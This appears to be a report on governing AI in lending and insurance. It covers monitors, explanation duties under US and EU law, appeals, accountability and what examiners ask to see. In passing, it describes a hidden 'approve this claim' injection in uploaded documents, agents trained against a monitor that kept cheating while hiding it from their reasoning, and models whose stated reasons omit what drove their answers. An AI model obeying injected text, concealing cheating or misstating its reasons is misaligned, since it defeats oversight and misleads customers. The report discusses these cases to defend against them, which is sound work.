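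An AI monitor can read every step, but people still have to review its alerts. Suppose eight of the 8,000 steps are wrong, and the monitor catches seven of them but also flags 1% of the correct ones. It will raise about 87 alerts, 80 of them false. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take one employee the whole day. If the monitor instead checks only the four steps per claim that change a record, send a letter or move money, it will raise about eight false alerts. It may still catch many of the earlier mistakes, since a wrong excess, for example, leads to a wrong payment.

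Ordinary software should do every check that can be written as a fixed rule, such as whether a payment is within the limit. It is cheaper than an AI monitor, and a persuasive message cannot change its result. An AI monitor is more useful for questions that need judgement, such as whether a photograph shows the damage described in the claim.

The monitor should also compare the proposed payment with the insurer's own records instead of relying on the agent's account of them. A claimant could hide an instruction such as "approve this claim" in an uploaded document, and both the agent and a monitor that reads the document might follow it. Training can also make the agent's account less reliable. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which developers used a monitor's verdicts to train agents, and the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their written reasoning. If a vendor trains an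 agent this way, the insurer should test the monitor again with seeded errors.

A monitor can safely pause an agent or hold a payment, provided that someone reviews held payments the same day. It should not be able to approve an exception, raise a limit or restart an agent, because a mistake there would remove the protection the monitor is meant to provide. People also have to decide what counts as an error and how many errors the firm will tolerate. If the monitor flags 600 customers who may have received £100 too little, someone at the insurer has to check whether it is right, pay any customers who are owed money and decide whether the agent should be restarted.

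## Giving customers reasons and a way to contest decisions

Sometimes only the customer can tell that a decision was wrong. In the earlier lending example, a bank's software mistook a cancelled direct debit for a missed payment, and the bank automatically refused the bakery's loan. The baker could correct the mistake in a minute, but only if the bank gives the missed payment as its reason and someone there can act on the correction.

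### What US lenders have to explain

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a US lender takes "adverse action" when it refuses an application, or cuts or closes a customer's existing credit, and the customer is then entitled to specific reasons. The lender generally has 30 days to send a notice that either gives the reasons or tells the customer how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, rules out vague reasons such as "internal standards" or a failure to reach the qualifying score. Its official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the customer, and that lenders must disclose the real reasons, such as the age of a car, even if the customer can't see why they are relevant.

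These rules were easy to follow when a credit score was a short list of points. Two federal circulars addressed newer models. The first, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), covered models so complex that the lender can't identify why it refused an applicant. The lender must still give specific reasons, so it can't lawfully use a model that prevents it from doing so.

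In the second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not choose a reason from the checklist on its sample forms when none of the listed reasons was accurate. For example, if a model refused someone because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rules.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency held that nobody can rely on guidance that goes beyond the law, and that lawful guidance should return only if it reduces the burden of compliance. But the Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, with no exception for complex models, so a lender would be unwise to treat the withdrawal as permission to send vaguer letters. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, also explains how lawyers can keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

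Under ECOA, applicants who are refused a loan can demand reasons, but borrowers who accept one at a high rate usually cannot. If the lender used a credit report to set the rate, another federal law generally requires it to notify borrowers who got materially worse terms, or to send every applicant their credit score. Neither notice has to explain the lender's own pricing model. Insurers must also notify customers when a credit report leads to a refusal or a higher premium.

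### Working out the reasons from a model

If a model adds up points, the lender can see which facts lowered the applicant's score the most. In more complex models the facts interact, so lenders often use Shapley values, a method that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from a joint effort.

Suppose a lender compares an applicant with a typical approved borrower. High card use (owing a large share of the card limit) lowers the score by 40 points on its own, and low income lowers it by 20. Together they lower it by 90, with the extra 30 points arising because the model penalizes high card use more when income is low. The method adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one lowers the score.

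| Order | Points lost to card use | Points lost to low income |
|---|---|---|
| Card use first | 40 | 50 |
| Income first | 70 | 20 |
| Average | 55 | 35 |

The lender would therefore give high card use as the main reason and low income as the second. The two values always add up to the full 90 points, and a fact the model does not use gets zero.

Three facts can be ordered in six ways, and 20 facts in more than two quintillion. Software therefore uses shortcuts or samples some of the orders at random. Sampled values vary slightly from run to run, which can change which of two reasons with similar values ranks higher, so the lender should save the values used for each letter.

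### Where the calculation can mislead

The result depends on the baseline, which is the borrower the lender compares the applicant with. Suppose the lender instead uses someone who only just qualified and who also has high card use. The applicant now differs only in income, so income accounts for the whole 50-point gap and becomes the main reason, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

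Regulation B's commentary allows a lender to compare an applicant either with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants. The lender should choose one baseline in advance and use it for everyone. It should also check how often the other baseline would have produced a different main reason, because a reason that changes easily gives the customer weak guidance.

Related inputs can hide the main reason for a decision. If a model uses both the share of the card limit owed and the amount owed, the method may split card debt's 55 points into 28 and 27. Low income, at 35, would then top the list, although card debt counted more against the applicant. The lender can avoid this by adding up the values for related inputs before ranking them. It also needs to check for impossible combinations, such as a large card balance with no card use, because the calculation may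 involve scoring people unlike anyone in the model's data.

Even a correct calculation may not tell the applicant what to do. Suppose the applicant missed the pass mark by 60 points. Paying off their cards would remove 70 points, leaving only the 20-point penalty for low income, and they would pass. But card use has a Shapley value of 55, which suggests that paying off the cards would not be enough. The lender should therefore also work out which realistic changes would have led to approval. "With your card balance below £1,500, you would have qualified" is much more useful than a ranking of factors, provided the letter makes clear that the lender's criteria may change.

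The calculation also doesn't check whether the data is correct. For the bakery, it would correctly identify the recorded missed payment as the main reason for refusal, even though the bakery hadn't missed one. The baker could spot the mistake if the reason given was "Missed payment on 3 March, van lease", but probably not if it was "payment history".

### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can explain its recommendation clearly, but the explanation may leave out what produced the recommendation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models the same questions with and without a hint at the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether the hint appeared in its written reasoning. In those cases, it appeared on average 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

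In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which is closer to lending, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues changed one detail at a time in applications for loans, jobs and university places. They looked for details that shifted a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasons. Across six models, they found several, including the applicant's command of English and formality of writing. A refusal letter based on those models' stated reasons could have sounded sensible but misstated why the applicant was refused.

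Newer models' explanations may be more faithful, but a lender can't tell by reading them. It can test a stated reason by changing the fact behind it. If the stated reason is the bakery's short trading history, the lender can change that to ten years, keep everything else the same, and run the application several times, because the answers vary. If the refusal rate stays the same, either the trading history made little difference or some other problem was enough to cause a refusal. Either way, the letter needs more work. The lender should also change facts that the explanation left out, since an undisclosed reason may be unlawful.

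It is safer to let a conventional model make the decision, calculate the reasons from that model, and use the language model only to word the letter. Software can then check that the letter contains the calculated reasons and no others. The FSB advises firms to use more explainable AI where appropriate and feasible, or to consider compensating controls. For US credit decisions, those controls can't replace the reasons. A bank that had a person review every refusal would still break the law if nobody could explain the reasons for it.

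### When a score counts as the decision in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of an online loan application. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, the law authorises it, or the customer explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the customer have a person intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the firm relies on a law that authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

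Many firms assumed that Article 22 didn't apply if an employee made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited that argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a low score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's step counted as a decision, the applicant could not have got an explanation of the score, because the agency would not have owed one and the lender would not have known how the score was produced.

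The court didn't say how much reliance on a score is too much, but a bank can measure its own reliance by checking how often credit officers override the score. If 1,000 applicants score below the cut-off and officers approve six of them, the score effectively determines the outcome. If officers approve 150, for reasons they record, they are probably using their own judgement. The SCHUFA case concerned a score from an outside agency, but the same reasoning could apply to a bank's own scores, so a bank should check both kinds.

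### What explanation Europeans can demand

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what that means in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile-phone company had refused someone a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

According to the court, the customer must be able to understand which of their personal data the firm used and how it used them to reach the result. Providing the algorithm or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow either. The court suggested that the firm could tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. For example, the firm might tell the applicant in the Shapley example that typical card use would have raised the score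 by 70 points.

A firm can't refuse to explain a decision simply by calling its model a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Since 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has gone further for most consumer loans of up to €100,000, excluding mortgages. If a credit assessment involves automated processing, the borrower can demand a clear explanation, give their own view and ask for a person to review the decision. These rights apply even if the processing wasn't the sole basis for the decision, so a lender can't avoid its duties by having an employee sign off on the decision. The details depend on each country's law implementing the directive.

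The UK, by contrast, has loosened its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 in February 2026, and firms can now make most solely automated decisions without having to meet one of the three conditions. They must still tell customers about the decision and let them comment, reach a person and contest it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which affects life insurers. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so an employee's quick signature is a poor defence in the UK too.

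UK customers can also complain under the FCA's rules. A firm generally has eight weeks to give its final response, after which the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Small businesses such as the bakery can use the ombudsman too.

### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but never put it into effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law firm Cooley notes that the new law no longer requires risk-management policies or annual impact assessments, but also removes the old law's narrow exemption for banks and credit unions.

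Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that "materially influence" decisions about an individual's access to lending, insurance and several other services. If the outcome is bad for the customer, the firm must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The customer can have wrong data corrected and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", get a human review. Unlike ECOA's notices, these rights can extend to customers who accept a much worse price, if the price is likely to limit their access to the service. A lender can use a single notice for both laws if it includes everything Colorado requires.

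The law has large gaps. It treats insurers that fall under Colorado's separate insurance law as compliant in their insurance business, and it mostly excludes controls against fraud, money laundering and sanctions breaches. Customers can't sue under it, and until 2030 the attorney general usually has to give a firm 60 days to correct a fixable violation.

Colorado's definition of human review is nonetheless one of the clearest so far. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant evidence, understand the system's limitations, and not "default to the system output". The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft, adds that the reviewer should, where feasible, be independent of whoever made the original decision.

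One example in the draft undermines this. A shop refuses a customer a store card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, but doesn't have to look at the underlying evidence. If the score was low because another person's debts were on the customer's file, the reviewer would still find that the system had worked properly. The reviewer should at least ask whether the customer disputes the score.

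The department revised the draft on 6 October, and the dispute over it continued at a hearing later that month. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, had asked the department to let firms refuse to review some high-volume decisions, such as credit-card denials, if the notice clearly states the criteria. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations wanted stronger rules. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least 12 months to comply after the rules become final. The department had promised only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

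The Chamber has a point about timing, since firms can't build a process around rules that may appear days before they apply. SIFMA's argument is weaker, because not everyone who is refused will ask for a review. If a bank refuses 100,000 card applications a year and 2% of those applicants ask for a review, at 20 minutes each the reviews would take about 670 hours, less than half of one employee's year. Clear criteria also don't help someone whose data is wrong, unless a person at the bank can correct the result.

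California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but apply to fewer systems. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover only systems that make significant decisions without real human involvement, and that insurance isn't on the list of significant decisions. A covered business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. California's privacy law also exempts much of the customer data that banks hold under federal financial-privacy law, so a bank needs to check which of its systems the rules still cover.

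### An appeal that can change the outcome

A firm needs a working appeal process wherever it operates, and most of Colorado's draft is a good template for one. The refusal letter should link directly to a short form where the customer can dispute a fact, explain what the system missed and attach evidence. The reviewer should not report to the person who made the first decision, and should read the customer's evidence before seeing the AI's score.

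The reviewer's next step depends on the type of mistake. The baker sends proof that the bakery had sold the van, ended the lease and cancelled the direct debit. The reviewer corrects the record and reruns the model, and the bakery's estimated chance of default falls from 18% to 6.3%. Under the bank's rules, a credit officer now has to consider the loan. The bank should make clear that the baker may still not get it.

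If the data were correct but left out the roadworks outside the bakery, rerunning the model would produce the same score. The reviewer must be able to consider a letter from the council about the roadworks and approve the loan despite the score. Reviewers can't fix this kind of mistake if the software only lets them correct data and press "recalculate".

Colorado's draft gives firms 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to answer it. These are reasonable outer limits, but a bakery with a broken oven can't wait 45 days. A firm should answer urgent cases first, perhaps within two working days if a customer has lost cover or can't reach their money. Where it can, it should pause the decision during the review, as the draft requires. An insurer can usually keep a policy in force until the review ends. A bank can't pause a refusal in the same way, but it can keep the quoted interest rate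 available.

A correction has to reach every place that holds the wrong data, which may include the credit agency, the vendor and any shared fraud database. Otherwise the next application will fail for the same reason. Under Colorado's draft, the customer's word is enough to establish that information is wrong if the firm got it from someone else and has no documents to support it. The law doesn't require firms to correct scores or predictions, so they should recalculate any score that used the wrong fact.

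The reply should address the customer's evidence, not just repeat how the system works. If the reviewer upholds the refusal, it should tell the baker why the letter about the roadworks didn't change the result and where to complain next.

Firms can test an appeal process much as they test reviewers with seeded errors. A firm could submit 20 invented appeals, each contesting a known mistake and including the evidence to prove it, and record how many lead to the right correction and how long they take. It should submit some by phone and some in imperfect English. If online appeals succeed but phone appeals get lost, the process fails the customers who may find it hardest to try again.

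### Finding the other customers

The baker's appeal shows a fault that probably affected other applicants, most of whom won't appeal. The bank should find out when the software began misreading cancelled direct debits, then check every application since then for the same error.

Suppose the bank finds 300 applications with a cancelled direct debit, and the software had misread 180 of them. The bank corrects those 180, reruns its model, and finds that 40 businesses it refused automatically should have gone to a credit officer or received a loan, and 25 borrowers should have paid a lower rate. The other 115 results stay the same, but the bank still has to correct those customers' records.

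The 25 borrowers are the easier group to compensate. If one of them borrowed £60,000 at 10% instead of 8.5%, the mistake cost up to £900 in the first year. The bank should refund the difference and lower the rate.

The bank should offer to reconsider the 40 applicants it refused, without a new application form or another credit check that other lenders can see. Some will no longer need the money. Others will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or lost business while they waited. An invitation to apply again would not repair that harm, so the bank should also ask applicants what they lost because of the refusal.

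## Who is accountable, and what supervisors ask to see

The bank whose software misread 180 cancelled direct debits now has to work out who should have prevented the error. A vendor wrote the software, the lending department bought it, risk staff approved it, and credit officers signed some of the decisions. Unless the bank defined each party's responsibilities beforehand, they can all blame one another. Supervisors increasingly want to see those responsibilities in writing, with evidence that people carried them out.

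### Who does what

Most banks and insurers separate the people who run an activity from the risk staff who challenge them and the auditors who later check both. The table applies this separation to the medical-record summariser that helps adjusters decide injury claims.

| Who | Main task | Power they need | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner (head of injury claims) | Decides how adjusters use the summaries | Control of caseloads and settings, and authority to stop the system | Running it outside its limits or with too few reviewers |
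| Reviewer (adjuster) | Checks the summary and decides the claim | The full record, enough time, and freedom to reject the summary | Carelessness on files they had the means to check |
| Independent risk staff | Validate the system and challenge its risk rating | Access for testing, and authority to block a launch | Approving faults that proper tests would have found |
| Internal audit | Checks that the controls work in practice | Access to logs, staff and test results | Overlooking a control that exists only on paper |
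| Board | Sets how much harm the firm will tolerate, and funds the controls | Plain reports on errors and incidents | Accepting a known danger, or never asking about it |
| Vendor | Builds the system, announces changes and repairs faults | Prompt reports of errors from the insurer | What the contract promises |

An insurer answers to the customer and the supervisor for its vendor's mistakes. It can try to recover its losses from the vendor.

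### How blame settles on the reviewer

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argued, the nearest person can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had relied on a light that seemed to show the valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

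An adjuster can easily end up in the same position. Suppose a vendor's update makes the summariser skip every second page of double-sided scans. An adjuster with three minutes to review a 60-page record then refuses a valid claim because the supporting evidence was on a skipped page. The file shows the adjuster's name and a ticked box that reads "I have reviewed the full record". An investigator who looks only at the file will conclude that the adjuster was careless.

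Using the table, the investigator would also ask who set the three-minute target, who accepted a contract that didn't require notice of updates, and why nobody retested the system. The head of injury claims and the risk staff had the power to prevent the error, but the adjuster didn't, because nobody can read 60 pages in three minutes. An adjuster who had half an hour but approved the refusal after four seconds would have had that power.

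The insurer should also remove the tick box or make its declaration true. A declaration that staff can't honestly make prevents no errors and mainly shifts the blame. Before launch, the insurer can test the table by taking five plausible errors, such as the missing pages, and asking who could most easily stop each one. The table is wrong if that person's row doesn't mention the error.

### Named managers in the UK

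The clearest legal model of personal responsibility is the UK's senior managers regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and insurers since 2018. Regulators must approve people before they take the most senior jobs, and each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager personally, but they must show that the manager failed to take steps that someone in that job could reasonably have taken.

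In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Sabis, a company in the same group, had built the platform and ran it. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB supervised Sabis properly or had enough assurance that Sabis was ready. This was an ordinary IT project, but a manager who accepts an AI vendor's word that its claims model works could have the same problem.

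The regime has no senior role specifically for AI. The FCA said in 2024 that technology normally falls to the chief operations officer and overall risk controls to the chief risk officer. The head of lending presumably answers for lending decisions. Each of the three may assume that another is watching the credit model. A firm can avoid this by making one of them responsible for each high-risk system and recording it in that person's statement of responsibilities.

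What counts as reasonable steps for AI is also unclear. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need. Until it does, managers are safest keeping records of what they asked, what the tests found and what they changed. The regime's practical force is hard to judge because regulators have fined very few people under it.

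### What to ask of a vendor

The firm needs four things from a vendor's contract. The last column of the table shows what it can do if the vendor refuses.

| Contract term | What it allows | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Testing rights | Running the firm's own cases, including tests for bias, and showing supervisors the results | Testing with invented cases through ordinary customer access |
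| Notice of updates | Retesting before a change affects customers | Running a fixed set of cases every week |
| Logs | Reconstructing how the system reached a result | Recording every input and output on the firm's own computers |
| Exit | Keeping the service, and recovering data and settings, while the firm moves to another system | A tested alternative, and staff who can do the work by hand |

According to the NAIC, Imsirovic, the AM Best analyst, told US insurance regulators that testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to get than other controls. Large vendors sell on standard terms and have little reason to change them for a small insurer. They may treat details of their models as trade secrets. A vendor that builds on another company's language model may be unable to promise notice of updates because it doesn't get any itself.

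In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had supplied it.

Regulators differ in how much they help banks negotiate with vendors. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires audit rights and exit terms in contracts for technology that supports critical functions. A small bank can cite those requirements when negotiating. US bank regulators leave more to the bank. In their 2023 guidance on vendors, they acknowledge that some banks have little bargaining power and suggest that these banks consider negotiating as a group, using another vendor or doing the work in-house. A bank that signs anyway is supposed to understand the remaining risks and decide whether they are acceptable.

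The substitutes in the table are weaker than the contract terms. A weekly test may not reveal an update until six days after it started affecting claims, and logs on the firm's own computers won't show what happened inside the vendor's system. If the firm can get neither notice nor testing rights for a system that refuses claims, it should buy a different one. For a summariser, the substitutes may be enough if adjusters check the summaries against the records.

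An exit clause is of little use if the firm can't do the work without the vendor. Suppose adjusters need an extra 15 minutes per claim without the summaries, and 200 claims a day involve medical records. Switching off the summariser would add 50 hours of work a day, enough to occupy seven or eight people. The insurer should identify those people in advance. Imsirovic calls this issue portability, meaning how hard it is to replace a tool or withdraw it from an important workflow.

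### When many firms use one supplier

In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the three largest model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. Concentration can be higher than such figures suggest, because several vendors may build their products on the same language model.

Suppose ten insurers each handle 1,000 claims a day with the same vendor's software, and an update raises the refusal rate from 8% to 11%. Each insurer has 30 more refusals a day and may attribute them to bad weather or a new product. Someone who could see all ten insurers' data would find 300 more refusals a day, starting on the same morning. Leaving the vendor would also be harder than each insurer assumed in its exit plan, since all ten might turn to the same competitor that week.

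A single firm can do little about this except ask each vendor which model its product uses and make sure the backup uses a different one. Supervisors can do more. In November 2025, EU authorities named 19 technology suppliers that they consider critical to the financial system and will oversee directly. The list includes the largest cloud companies but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

US insurance regulators are considering a registry of the vendors that supply AI models and data to insurers, so that regulators can see which outside models and data insurers use (Alston & Bird, 2026). Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reports that the regulators may narrow the conditions that require a vendor to register, after industry comments. A narrower registry would spare small vendors some paperwork, but it should still include any company whose model underlies several vendors' products,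 because individual insurers can't see those connections.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

A firm that uses a general-purpose language model also has to follow its developer's rules, which can be stricter than the law. The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 treats insurance underwriting, claims processing, coverage decisions, loan approvals and creditworthiness assessments as high-risk uses when the results reach consumers. For these uses, a qualified professional must review the advice or decision before it becomes final, and the firm must tell consumers that it uses AI. OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibit firms from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including insurance, credit and other financial activities.

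Developers revise these policies, so a firm should check the current text and its own contract, and check both again at every renewal. A firm that buys the model through a vendor should do the same, since the developer's rules normally apply there too.

The rules could affect the agent described earlier that settles small property claims, because it pays up to £500 without human approval. Under OpenAI's wording, the insurer could argue that £320 for a broken fence isn't high-stakes. Anthropic's policy sets no minimum sum. Its review rule covers advice, recommendations and subjective decisions about individuals, so the insurer would have to argue that applying a price list to a fence isn't subjective. Before launch, the insurer should ask the developer to state in writing whether its rules cover the agent. The developer could cut off access if it decides the insurer has broken its policy,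 and the insurer would then need its exit plan at once.

Neither policy sets a standard for the quality of the review, so compliance with a developer's policy is poor evidence that oversight works.

### Who pays when insurance excludes AI

A firm's own business insurance may not cover an expensive AI error, because insurers have begun to exclude such errors. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. General liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so they matter less to a bank than professional liability cover does. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability and for directors' and officers' policies. It removes cover for claims that arise from any actual or alleged use of AI.

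Under such a clause, a bank could lose cover for a bad lending decision because a language model had summarised one document in the file. Suppose a faulty credit model costs a bank £3 million in compensation, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees of £200,000. If the bank's professional liability policy excludes AI, the bank pays the other £2.8 million itself.

The business owner should read the vendor's liability cap and the firm's insurance policies together before launch. Some insurers, including Munich Re since 2018, sell separate cover for AI errors, but they will probably want to see test results first.

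### What insurance examiners ask

The NAIC's 2023 Model Bulletin tells insurers to keep a written programme for governing AI, with controls that match the risk. About half the US states have adopted it. It explains how existing insurance law applies to AI and creates no new offences. It also recommends audit rights in vendor contracts where these are appropriate and available, so regulators knew insurers might not get them.

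An insurer can have a well-written programme that nobody follows. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the NAIC's AI working group spent most of its March 2026 meeting on how to put the bulletin into practice. The group's main tool for this is the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of questionnaires for state examiners. Twelve states began testing it that month: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used it in formal examinations, and others sent it as a survey or data request (NAIC, 2026).

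The September draft has four exhibits. In Exhibit A, insurers count their AI systems in each area of work, from marketing to reinsurance, and say how many models directly affect consumers or could materially affect the company's finances. Exhibit B covers the governance programme. Insurers have to explain whether a human is in the loop, how they find and resolve errors, whether they cut staff when they introduced a system, and whether the people who test it are independent of those who built it.

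Insurers use Exhibit C to give details of each high-risk model, including its version, its limitations, the date of its last test and any action regulators have taken over it. Exhibit D lists 25 types of data, such as social media, facial analysis and education level. For each type that a model uses, the insurer must explain how and name any outside supplier. Examiners can begin with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI.

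The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluations Optional Supplemental Exhibits for State Regulators*, an earlier draft, had a checklist on "residual" risk, the risk that remains after controls. The September draft instead concerns inherent risk, the risk before any controls. This change should make insurers' answers more honest, because an insurer can no longer make a claims system look safe by assuming that adjusters catch its mistakes.

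The draft still has a gap. It defines a system as having "direct consumer impact" if it makes a decision or suggests one to a person, and as "support" if it only provides information. An insurer could classify its medical-record summariser as support and leave it out of the consumer-impact columns, although a page the summariser misses can decide a claim. Insurers also set their own criteria for which models are high-risk. Examiners can ask for the full list of models and the reasons for each rating, and should whenever an insurer reports many claims systems but few high-risk ones.

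The NAIC planned to adopt a final version of the Supplement at its autumn meeting, after two more rounds of comments. The NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting Tentative Agenda* (2026) scheduled the working group for 16 November. Insurers should confirm the result with the NAIC before they rely on the draft's wording. Fenwick's *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation* explains that adoption wouldn't oblige any state to use the Supplement, but insurers have to answer if their state does. Fenwick adds that the pilot will help regulators decide whether they also need a model law. States can also act alone. California's insurance department is asking insurers how they use AI and plans a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

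### The industry's objections

Hilton (2025) reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups criticised the project heavily from the start. Much of the argument is about scope. In December 2025 the American Council of Life Insurers proposed excluding algorithms that don't make decisions autonomously (NAIC, 2026). Wisconsin's insurance commissioner, Nathan Houdek, later said that the wording would stay broad during the pilot so that regulators could collect more information, and that they might narrow it afterwards (NAIC minutes, 2026).

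The life insurers' proposal would save a lot of work, since insurers use many small tools that only advise people. But it would also exclude from examination most of the systems that affect claims, because insurers rarely let AI refuse a claim on its own. UnitedHealth, for example, could argue that nH Predict was exempt because, by its account, only physicians deny care.

The objection is stronger for old statistical methods. For decades, insurers have used generalized linear models, which combine weighted facts about a customer into a price or probability. Regulators already examine many of these models when insurers file their rates. The September draft includes them but counts them separately, so an examiner can set them aside. This compromise is sensible because old models can discriminate too.

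Insurers that operate in many states also risk answering the same questions repeatedly. The September draft allows, but does not require, a regulator to accept answers that an insurer has already given another state, if they are still current. A national insurer could therefore still receive a dozen slightly different questionnaires. States could reduce this repeated work without learning any less by agreeing on one format for the list of models.

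### What bank examiners ask

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September 2026, the agencies' umbrella group published a guide to examining AI, with questions, documents to request and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A state-chartered bank can rehearse for an examination by having its auditors ask the business owner of one high-risk system the guide's questions and request the documents it lists.

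Federal examiners have less guidance to work from. Cain points out in *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations* that the council that coordinates their methods has not issued a booklet on AI. Banks therefore have to prepare by applying the council's existing expectations to AI. The main federal guidance on models, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI and agents.

In *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects examiners to borrow from a financial-sector framework that divides AI governance into 230 control objectives. It says examiners will ask where each control operates and who owns it, review test results, and check that problems were fixed. Law firms have a commercial interest in such predictions because they sell help preparing for examinations, but this one is plausible because examiners already inspect banks' IT security this way.

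For a high-risk system, a bank should at least be able to say who can shut it down, when they last tested the shutdown, which named person oversees the system, and which vendors could change it. If a committee oversees it, an examiner will probably ask which member would respond to an urgent problem outside business hours.

### Four kinds of evidence

Imsirovic told the NAIC working group that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance in practice. He named four areas in which a company should be able to show more than a policy:

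- an inventory that shows which decisions each system affects and how much it can do alone
- validation and monitoring records, including what the company did when it found a problem
- an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process
- proof that the company can detect a vendor's change, test its effect, and stop the system or return to a safe version

These are an analyst's suggestions and not part of AM Best's rating method. Imsirovic also said he had not seen much written documentation from insurers. He thinks their biggest weakness is that they add AI tools without redesigning the work around them. After a pilot succeeds, more people use the tool, but nobody changes the caseloads or decides who is accountable.

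Of the four, an example of a person changing a result is the hardest to produce if the review isn't real. Any insurer can write that a human is in the loop, but one whose adjusters have never rejected a summary will have no example to show. If that is because its system is nearly perfect, it should have test results to prove it.

### A sample evidence file

Suppose an examiner asks an insurer about its medical-record summariser. The table compares the answer the insurer could take from a policy with what a good file would contain.

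| Area | Answer from a policy | Evidence in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | "We list all our AI systems" | The permitted use (English-language records of up to 60 pages), a ban on refusing claims from the summary alone, the owner's name, the vendor and the underlying model |
| Validation and monitoring | "We test before launch and monitor performance" | Results from 300 past claims, with three serious errors against the adjusters' nine; the approval from risk staff; weekly checks of 200 summaries; the response to each alert |
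| Human oversight | "A human is in the loop" | A test in which adjusters caught 26 of 40 seeded errors; the cut in caseloads that followed; the date of the next test; the case described below |
| Vendor controls | "Our contract requires notice of changes" | The vendor's notice of an update in April; a retest that found five new errors in 600 cases; the decision to stay on the old version; a timed shutdown drill |

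The human-oversight case might begin on 12 March, when a summary showed no treatment for a driver after an accident. The adjuster opened the record, found six weeks of physiotherapy on page 41, paid the claim and reported the error. The head of injury claims found that the software was missing pages in one hospital's new format and stopped using summaries for that hospital the same day. Adjusters then reread the 90 records from that hospital that the software had already summarised, found four wrongly refused claims and paid those customers.

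The file should include the faulty summary, page 41, the adjuster's note, the order to stop using the summaries, and the dates of the four payments. An examiner can then follow the error from its discovery to the last customer, which would not be possible from a statement that "staff identified and resolved an issue."

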